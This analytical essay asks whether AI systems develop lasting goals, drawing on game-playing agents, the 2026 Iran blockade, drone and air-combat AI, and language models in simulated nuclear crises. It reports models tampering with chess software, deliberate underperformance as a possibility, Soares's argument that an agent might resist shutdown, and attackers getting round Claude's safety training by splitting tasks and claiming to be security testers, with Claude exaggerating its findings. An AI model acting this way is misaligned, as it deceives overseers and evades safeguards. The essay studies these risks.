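In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported a Minecraft run that avoided this difficulty. *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures* (Claudel, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents divided the work and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, without human help. They did not see the screen or press any keys. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* adds that they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times on the Easy setting, at an estimated cost of $520. The agents kept working towards a distant result for 27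 hours, far longer than SIMA's ten-second tasks, but they did so in only one game.

### Language models at chess, Werewolf and poker

General-purpose language models can play many games from a description of the rules. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, began comparing them in its Game Arena in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition. Chessdom reports that the models received the position as text, had no tools, and got no help checking that their moves were legal. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch announcement as saying that language models were doing "not very well" at games.

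By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes them as much stronger than the previous generation. They also led in Werewolf, in which a team of villagers uses conversation to try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. For example, they detected when a player's votes did not match the player's claims. Kaggle also added two-player no-limit poker, with the top eight models competing against one another.

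These rankings compare language models only with each other, so first place does not show how close a model is to a specialised program. In chess, the gap is probably still large for a model playing without tools. Kelly says the models rely on pattern recognition to pick out a few moves, whereas Stockfish runs vast searches. In two-player poker, a model's win over other models is much weaker evidence of skill than Libratus's win over professionals.

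A language model that can write and run code could narrow the gap by building a specialised player, as in the Connect Four experiment.

### Has breadth brought persistence?

Breadth and persistence are separate properties, so a system could be very general and still keep no goal after its task ends. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and a system can be high on one scale and low on another.

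A system would be closer to having lasting goals if it could remember earlier episodes, choose its own tasks, or go on learning after its release. The table includes two systems from earlier sections for comparison.

| System | Memory beyond one episode | Choice of tasks | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | None | Its training system chose them | None |
| AdA | Kept between trials of one task, then cleared | Its training system chose them | Only in memory, until the task ended |
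| SIMA | None | People gave instructions | None |
| SIMA 2 | Short; Gemini Pro can extend it with written summaries during long tasks | People gave instructions; Gemini could set practice tasks | Only in practice rounds that its developers ran |
| Libratus | Kept records of opponents' bets | Its developers set one game | Repaired its strategy overnight |
| Language models in CodeClash | Kept notes and code in files | The tournament set the aim | Revised their programs between rounds, but not their own weights |

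Breadth has not brought persistence so far. Libratus played only poker, but it learned more between days of play than SIMA could between tasks in any of its games. The broadest systems keep little from one task to the next because their developers wanted them to follow each new instruction.

Even a system with all three abilities would not necessarily have a persistent goal, because it could keep its knowledge without keeping a goal. Developers could check whether a system sacrifices today's result for a later one. They could also repeat Stooke and colleagues' test with learning switched on, by training a system on one goal for a while and then checking whether that goal affects its behaviour under the next.

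The way developers choose tasks can link episodes. XLand's filter dropped tasks once the agent did well on them, so the agent's results in one episode affected which tasks it was given later. In principle, an agent could keep its training easy by doing badly on purpose. XLand's outer loop gave agents little reason to do this, because it compared them on separate tasks. But Krueger and colleagues found that a similar outer loop could favour learners that gave up reward now for more later, so deliberate failure is worth testing for.

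SIMA 2's practice system comes closest to having a long-term aim. A Gemini model chooses SIMA 2's tasks to improve its skills over many episodes. Google DeepMind started that process and decided what it should improve. If the process had no end date, SIMA 2 and the Gemini model together would have a persistent goal, much like the model that keeps improving a firm's trading programs.

These systems are weaker evidence about competition than AlphaGo or Ataraxos. XLand's agents played against other trained agents, and SIMA's tasks were single-player. Abi Raad and colleagues say they focused on getting SIMA to follow instructions instead of maximising a win rate. A persistent goal could hardly help with a ten-second instruction to mine a mineral, so SIMA's success without one is weak evidence that a system could do without one when it has to face the same rival for months.

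## What do games fix that conflict outside them leaves open?

When an AI system faces a rival for months, the rival has time to change what they are competing over. The psychologist Andrew Colman considers this normal in everyday strategic interactions, where people often deliberately change the rules and payoffs along the way. Go's rules stay fixed during a game, so Lee Sedol could surprise AlphaGo with a legal move but couldn't enlarge the board.

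The US blockade of Iran in 2026 shows how much a real conflict leaves open. War began on February 28, when US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran then tried to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. In April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. Each government has described its own actions as a response to the other's.

### The blockade, part by part

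*Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) explains that game theorists usually define a game by its players, actions, payoffs and information. Training a program to play also requires an end point, a referee and the chance to play again.

AlphaGo always had one opponent, but in the Gulf it is disputed who is taking part in the conflict. Naharnet's *Iran says will use 'all available means' to counter US blockade* (2026) reports that Iran-backed armed groups in Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq joined the war. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran warns Persian Gulf states against cooperating with US naval blockade* (2026) reports that on December 2 Iran's Foreign Ministry warned that any country taking part in the blockade would bear responsibility for the consequences. A Gulf state that let US warships refuel might consider itself a bystander while Iran treated it as a participant.

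The rules of Go fixed the legal moves that AlphaGo searched, but the terms of the US blockade changed within a day. *A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) recounts that President Trump announced a blockade of the whole strait on April 12, and that US Central Command soon restated it as a blockade of traffic to and from Iran. The US later set up a task force to disrupt land routes as well. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* argues that the law of blockade assumes a defined area, so it does not readily cover intercepting neutral ships in distant waters.

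The two sides also disagree about which actions are attacks. The US military said it reimposed the blockade in July because Iran had attacked commercial ships. Iran's Foreign Ministry calls the blockade itself an act of aggression and says that countering it is self-defence. If an Iranian boat fired on a US warship, that would count as an attack on the US account and as self-defence on Iran's. Anyone telling a program to respond only to attacks would first have to choose one of these accounts, and the opponent would be using the other.

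Stratego players know which pieces are hidden, and Ataraxos could check its guesses during training. In the Gulf there may be nothing to check a guess against. A legal article on Just Security cites reports that Iran has lost track of its own mines. On June 15 captains could not be sure whether the US blockade of Iranian ports still applied. Trump said he had ordered its immediate removal, but a US-led naval advisory centre warned that it remained in effect and that ships that failed to comply might come under fire (Xinhua's *Maritime advisory says U.S. blockade of Iranian ports remains in effect* (2026)).

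AlphaGo's payoff was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A government could judge a blockade by the ships it turns back, the revenue it denies Iran, the concessions it wins at the talks or the deaths it causes, and a policy that does well on one of these may do badly on another. The conflict also isn't zero-sum. Both governments agreed to an interim deal in June, so each presumably preferred it to more fighting. The guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in two-player poker therefore doesn't apply.

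The end point also moved. 6abc's *US restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026) reports that the US lifted the blockade in mid-June, a day after the deal was signed, and restored it in July as the deal unravelled. If a program had been choosing how to enforce the blockade, and its episode had ended when the deal was signed, it would have recorded a win. Even if its methods had made the deal more fragile, its objective would have included no penalty for that.

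A game's software decides who has won, and the players accept the result. In the Gulf, lawyers have found fault with both sides, but their opinions aren't binding. The Just Security article calls Iran's closing of the strait, its mining and its firing on neutral ships illegal. *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (Finucane and Ingber, 2026) argues that US attacks on neutral ships have exposed a tension between the law of blockade and the Charter's ban on force. Prize courts let a country's own judges decide whether it captured a ship lawfully, as if DeepMind had ruled on disputed moves in its Seoul match. The Trump administration is moving to revive these courts (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Moves to Revive Prize Courts for Vessel Seizures*).

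Replay may be the hardest part to replace. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that a chess program can try a move, see what follows and return to the same position. They also explain why reinforcement learning needs so many attempts when the reward comes late. If each step has a probability $q$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of still being on course after $H$ steps is

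$$(1-q)^H.$$

With $q = 0.01$, this is about 37% after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A program that plays millions of practice games can still find useful examples at those odds, but no government can fight 23,000 wars to find one. It can build a simulator, but its staff have to decide who the players are, what they can do and what counts as winning.

Other contests leave the same parts open, though not to the same degree:

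| Part of a game | Cyber intrusion | Fight between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Players | The victim may not know who is attacking | New firms enter, and regulators can step in |
| Permitted actions | An intruder can ignore the software and bribe an employee | A firm can cut prices, sue or lobby for a new law |
| Information | The victim may not know that anything has happened | Firms guess at one another's costs and plans |
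| Payoffs | Stolen data can be worth far more to one side than to the other | Profit this year may cost market share later |
| End point | Removing an intruder does not reveal whether another way in remains | A firm can lose money for years and still take the market |
| Referee | Governments disagree about when spying becomes an attack | Courts rule, but slowly and differently in each country |
| Replay | Defenders can practise on a copy of the network, but not on the people who use it | A firm can test a price in one town, where its rivals can watch |

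Cyber defence comes closest to a game in the chance to practise, and commerce comes closest in having a referee. The game results probably apply best to parts of these contests that people can isolate, such as finding flaws in a copy of a program.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage had already drawn a boundary of this kind around his influential 1954 theory of rational choice. In a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking before leaping means working out in advance what one would do in every situation that could arise. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) stresses that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a *small world*, one in which a person can do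 this.

Binmore notes that a game is a small world almost by definition. Go has far too many sequences of play for any computer to check, but the rules determine all of them. In a large world, new information can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered.

Savage's theory deals with new information through Bayes' rule. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is the new evidence, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

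Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance that Iran will keep the strait closed and a 30% chance that it will reopen it. Iran instead starts charging ships a toll for safe passage, which it has been trying to do, according to the Just Security article. Bayes' rule can move probability between the analyst's two hypotheses, but it can't give any to a third that started at zero, so the analyst has to draw up a new list of hypotheses.

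More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Binmore notes that nobody blames Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once, but he thinks it would be foolish not to think again after such a surprise. AlphaGo searched again after each of Lee's moves, but the rules stayed the same. A general-purpose language model is better placed than AlphaGo was because it was trained on text about tolls, mines and disputed treaties. It can suggest possibilities that its users had not listed, but it still has no complete list to search.

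### Bennett's hypergames

Savage's distinction concerns a single decision-maker. In 1977 Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* to describe conflicts in which the players see different games. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player,

$$H = \{G_1, \dots, G_n\}, \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of players as player $i$ sees it, $A_i$ the actions that $i$ thinks each of them has, and $R_i$ the preferences that $i$ thinks they have.

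Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed. Under the usual scoring, that player should always choose paper, since it beats rock and ties with itself, and those are the only options this player sees. The opponent then chooses scissors and wins every round. An equilibrium strategy therefore protects a player only against the actions in the player's own model. Bennett and a colleague analysed the fall of France in 1940 similarly, as a game in which French planners left out a major German attack through the Ardennes.

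In the simplest hypergames, no player realises that the others see the game differently. At the next level, at least one player realises this and can plan around the other's mistake or exploit it. The Gulf conflict is at least at this level, because each government has heard the other's account of who attacked whom. Either government may also be giving an account it doesn't believe, to win support.

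Researchers have applied the idea to commerce as well as war. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, studied decisions in the oil shipping business. *Hypergame theory in two-person conflicts with application to the Cuban missile conflicts* models the 1962 crisis, in which the United States called its naval blockade a "quarantine".

Hypergames are useful for disagreements that somebody has already noticed. The analyst still has to write down every player's game, so the model is another small world. Bennett also designed the method to explain conflicts afterwards, and Trencsenyi and colleagues found that practical systems often use simplified versions of it. A program could use a hypergame to track several accounts of what an opponent thinks is happening, without needing a goal beyond the current contest.

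### Does a surprising world require a steady aim?

Nate Soares thinks that large, surprising worlds favour systems that want things, in his behavioural sense of the word. His argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone trying to reach a distant target in the real world will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target after each obstacle will seldom reach the original one.
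3. A system that does reach distant targets must therefore keep turning back towards them, whatever gets in the way.
4. If people try to shut it down, they are one more obstacle.

Soares argues that a system couldn't avoid this by writing out a complete plan and then stopping, because the plan would be too big. If events could turn out in three ways each week, a plan for 26 weeks would need about 2.5 trillion branches, so something has to keep thinking as events unfold.

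Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he denies that being good at long tasks implies wanting anything. A system can be good at answering "Which action would do most to bring about X?" without wanting X. We can test this by asking the same system about Y. If it answers equally well, it was using its knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes, and the aim came from the question. People can then change what the system works towards by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to do this.

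Suppose naval officers had asked a planning system every morning which patrols would best keep ships out of Iranian ports. The system would have accounted for whatever Iran had done overnight, so the navy would have kept redirecting its efforts towards its goal, as Soares says it must. But the officers, rather than the system, would have supplied the steady aim. When the deal came in June, they could have asked how to reopen the ports instead.

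Christiano's reply shows that a system can plan without wanting anything, but people might still combine planning with something like wanting. The officers could tire of asking and write a program that sent the planner the same question every minute and carried out the answer. The planner would be no different, but planner and program together would behave as if they wanted the ports closed. The danger would depend largely on whether the officers could still change the question. The XLand agent did drop its old goal when it received a new one, but its tasks lasted only minutes.

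### How much does long-range strategy pay?

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would gain much from long-term strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage. The further ahead a forecast looks, the more the outcome depends on chance, until an elaborate forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, for example, the most complex models help most over days and weeks.

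Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2 above. If long-range decisions rewarded raw reasoning ability more than other work does, one might expect the chief executives to score higher than the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because it compares people within a narrow range and companies choose their leaders for other qualities too. Barak and Edelman wrote before reinforcement learning had much success outside games, but their point about prediction doesn't depend on that.

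However, unpredictability harms a plan fixed in advance more than it harms regular replanning. Suppose one side can see only a week ahead but wins 60% of the weekly exchanges. If the weeks are independent, it has about a 93% chance of winning most of the exchanges in a 51-week contest. Soares can accept all of Barak and Edelman's claims about forecasting and still say that the winner kept returning to the same target for a year. But the winner could also be the kind of short-term AI that Barak and Edelman recommend, with people setting each week's exchange as a separate task.

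Short tasks can still have large effects. In 2025, researchers found that some language models told to win at chess interfered with the game's software. Winning one game is as bounded an objective as AlphaGo's, but a bounded objective doesn't keep a system within the rules if the system can act outside them. A system told to stop a particular tanker by midnight has an aim that lasts less than a day, but the way it stops the ship could start a wider war.

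### Who changes the objective?

When the rules change, people can either use an agent that keeps its own goal and works out what the change requires, or revise the objective themselves and redeploy bounded systems.

The agent's advantage is speed. If Iran found a new route for its oil, an agent aiming to cut off that oil could start looking for the route at once. It would be much less useful when its own side changed its mind. The US wanted Iranian ports closed in April, open in mid-June and closed again in July. An agent that kept the April aim would have been working against its own government in June, and if Soares is right, it might have treated the order to stop as an obstacle. Its developers could train it to accept such orders, but they would be relying on that training just when obeying conflicted most with its aim.

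Leaving revision to people keeps the objective under leaders' control but causes delay. If the rules change every $T$ days and a revision takes $R$ days, with $R$ smaller than $T$, the deployed systems have the wrong objective for a fraction $R/T$ of the time. With a three-day revision, the objective would be wrong 5% of the time if the rules changed every 60 days, and 75% of the time if they changed every four. The main turns in the blockade came weeks apart, so a few days' delay might have been tolerable. An intruder in a computer network can change methods within the hour, so a team that needed a day for each revision would never catch up.

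Part of that delay is shrinking. When Dota 2 changed, OpenAI's engineers had to modify their network and train it further, whereas someone can give a language model a new instruction in seconds. The model may still lack the skill the new situation requires, and people still have to notice the change and agree on what they want.

Human control can also fail through ordinary miscommunication. In June the president told ships the blockade was over, while the naval advisory centre told them it was not. A patrol system still following its old instructions could have fired on a ship whose captain believed the president. Commanders could reduce that risk by making every objective expire unless someone renewed it, although an opponent who learned the schedule might wait for a lapse.

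People could also let a system adapt on its own for a few hours, within limits on where it may go and what force it may use. For a blockade that changes over weeks, this would probably sacrifice little speed. In a network under attack, people would have to approve most responses beforehand, and the attacker would look for a method those responses didn't cover. An agent with a lasting aim would have its largest advantage in the network, where people would have the least time to correct it.

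## What has happened when such systems entered real or simulated conflict?

Developers have tried AI systems in contests between real aircraft, in simulated wars and on real computer networks. A drone race has most of the features that made Go manageable, with its fixed course, finish line and chance to race again, while a break-in at a company's network has almost none. To tell whether a system in such a contest had a lasting aim of its own, it helps to know who set its objective, how long the objective lasted, who could change it, and where the adaptation took place.

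### Drone racing

Racing pilots fly small quadcopters through a series of gates, steering by video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flew itself. The researchers trained its policy in simulation, rewarding it for getting closer to the next gate and keeping that gate in view. They then recorded real flights, measured the simulator's errors, used those measurements to correct it and trained the policy further.

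Swift raced three champions, who each had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in all. An equally good pilot would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the races show that Swift was on the champions' level but not that it was better. It flew the fastest race, by half a second. In its ten losses, it hit the other drone four times, hit a gate four times, and was slower only twice.

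Swift had no information about its opponent. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time. It also relied on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone used one camera and no external tracking system. Its best time in the knockout rounds was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time was 19.14. But at these speeds, staying in the air mattered as much as being fast. None of the drone's three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and it didn't record one in the final either. Two other AI teams lost to people in the quarter-finals without finishing.

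Most of the Delft team's problems had nothing to do with opponents. Sharp turns pushed the drone's accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the drone then lost track of its position and crashed. One of the team's fastest networks completed only two of its first four flights. The team then replaced impossible readings with predictions from a model of the drone's motion, and the network completed all three remaining flights. Electrical interference also corrupted up to 75% of the camera images on some flights. In a separate race between four AI drones, the Delft drone flew into another one because it could not detect other drones.

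The team did much of the adapting. During the event they trained several networks, from cautious to very fast, and after repairs they flew a cautious one to recalibrate the camera. They used their fastest network in the semi-final and final. Each network's objective covered a single run, and winning the tournament was the team's goal.

*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for war. The comparison fits the machines' speed better than their ability to fight, because a racing drone can win without detecting its opponents, whereas AlphaGo had to respond to every move Lee Sedol made.

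A human pilot also won the next championship, in January 2026, when Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an AI drone in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The Delft team won that year's multi-drone race, according to MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), so it had probably found a way around the problem that caused its earlier crash. Racing safely among both people and machines was still an open research question in *On Your Own* (2025).

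### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated duels between a program from the company Heron Systems and an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The program won all five. Banger had watched its earlier fights and tried evasive manoeuvres, which kept him alive for longer, but the Center for Public Integrity reports that he never fired a shot. In one duel he dived to 13,000 feet to draw the program towards the ground. For a few seconds it could not aim its gun low enough to hit him, but then it got behind him again.

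The set-up favoured the program in several ways. Each side had one aircraft and could use only its forward guns (DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020)). A machine has perfect information in a simulation, which no pilot has in a war (The Next Web (2020)). Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick, so he felt none of the forces that pilots normally use to sense what the aircraft is doing. DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat (Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020)).

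DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots who can take over. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. It did not say who won, so the flights are good evidence that AI can control a real fighter close to another aircraft, but not that it can beat a good pilot. As in the drone races, much of the adaptation took place on the ground, where engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

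### Language models in simulated crises

Like games, crisis simulations have a list of permitted actions and usually a last turn, but they describe the situation in words. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers wrote each country's history and goals into its instructions, and gave some countries the goal of overturning the existing order.

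"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" describes a simulation in which language models ran countries for two weeks. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none clearly de-escalated over the two weeks. In a scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

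In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the US and China to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

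The briefing also listed the president's priorities: protecting American service members, then limiting damage to the ships, then avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included this list. People had set the objective and ranked its parts, but they left the model to determine how much weight to give each part.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose its action, so it could bluff. It also had a record of its opponent's earlier behavior in the game. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing.

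Deadlines seemed to change how the models played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. In one deadline game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had adapted to this pattern and so wrongly predicted a conventional attack.

In Payne's games with deadlines, as in Cicero's Diplomacy games, nothing after the last turn counted, so a losing player had little reason to hold back. A system can therefore be more reckless when its objective ends soon than when its objective also covers the aftermath. Payne's games are only suggestive evidence of this, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without.

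The design of these games probably explains part of the escalation. Some players in Payne's scenarios read that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeatedly cited that as its reason for pressing on. The simulation also included random accidents, which could only make an action more severe. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe.

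Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, add that the models learned from a literature that covers threats and deterrence much more than backing down. They argue that such games provide evidence about language models but little about how human leaders would behave.

A different format produced far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, single multiple-choice questions about crises. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the chance of at least one in a game would be

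$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%.$$

That is still well short of 95%, so the scenarios, the interaction between players or the choice of models must account for the remaining gap. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. A government that asked such a model only once could easily mistake a chance answer for a considered recommendation.

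Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their result suggests that a careless or aggressive user could make a model escalate more just as easily.

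In all of these games, people wrote the models' aims into the instructions. The models pursued those aims over many turns, sometimes very cunningly, but there is no evidence from the experiments that a model carried an aim from one game to the next. The models also never played against humans, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a language model could outmanoeuvre an experienced diplomat or general.

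### Cyber operations

Unlike a game, a real intrusion has no declared end, and the defender never agreed to take part. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. It also said the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in attacks had shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

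Six months later Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

People made the few decisions that set the campaign's purpose, choosing the targets and approving each move to the next stage. They divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security testing. Within a task, Claude could respond to what it found without waiting for instructions. It also exaggerated some of its results and reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its findings.

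In this case, the attackers had the lasting aim. Claude kept notes that let the work resume after an interruption, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it wanted the stolen information or would have continued without the attackers. A campaign can therefore last for weeks even if the AI handles only one limited task at a time. This supports Drexler's claim that competition does not require open-ended agents, but it is hardly reassuring, because dividing the work made each task look harmless and helped the attackers get around Claude's safety training.

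Anthropic could describe only a campaign that it had caught, and attackers using models on their own computers may give them more freedom.

| Case | Who set the objective | How long it lasted | Who could change it | Where adaptation took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone races | Developers, through the reward | One race | Developers, between flights | In training and in repairs between flights |
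| AlphaDogfight | Developers, within DARPA's rules | One duel | Developers, between contests | In training, and in manoeuvres during the duel |
| X-62A flights | The test team | One exercise | The test team; safety pilots could end it at once | Mostly in software changes between flights |
| Crisis simulations | Researchers, in written instructions | One game | Researchers, between games | In the model's record of the current game |
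| Spying campaign | The attackers | One task for Claude, the whole campaign for the attackers | The attackers, at any stage | In Claude's work on each task, and in the attackers' decisions between stages |

### Judgment and speed

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. They treat machine learning as a way of making prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, whatever people use alongside it becomes more valuable, and prediction is useful only with good data and clear *judgment*, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI may predict whether it will rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

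The same division applies to a warship watching an approaching boat. Let $p$ be the probability that the boat is hostile, $B$ the benefit of stopping a hostile boat, and $C$ the harm of firing on a harmless one. Firing is worthwhile on average only if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If the captain considers firing on a harmless boat as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, the ship should fire when $p$, the probability that the boat is hostile, is above 50%. If firing on a harmless boat is 19 times as bad, $p$ has to be above 95%. Better sensors and better AI can improve the estimate of $p$, but they can't determine whether the right ratio is 1 or 19.

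If people do not supply that number, the system will still act as if it had one. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that gap may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. But an official who asked for advice would get the model's judgment along with its predictions, and might not notice.

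Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that armies will have the data and clear judgment that made AI useful to companies such as Amazon. Wars are rarer than purchases, so they provide less data, and the enemy has good reason to corrupt it. They expect AI to bring more uncertainty and disagreement to military organisations, which would make the human element in war more important.

Their argument establishes that human judgment will be valuable, but not that people will have time to use it. The Delft drone's network sent commands to its motors 500 times a second. Expert drone pilots take about 220 milliseconds to react, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, so the network would send about 110 commands before a person watching it could respond. A supervisor could stop such a machine, as the X-62A's safety pilots could, but could not approve its choices one by one. The attackers who used Claude chose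 to give up most of that control because doing so let a few people attack many organisations.

Leaders usually have more time to consider advice, which is partly why Drexler would leave strategy to people. But Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought. The model's output would then determine what was done, even though a person had approved every decision.

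People can still exercise judgment in advance, for example by setting the warship's threshold at 95% before it sails. But an opponent who worked out the threshold could make its boats look just harmless enough to get close.
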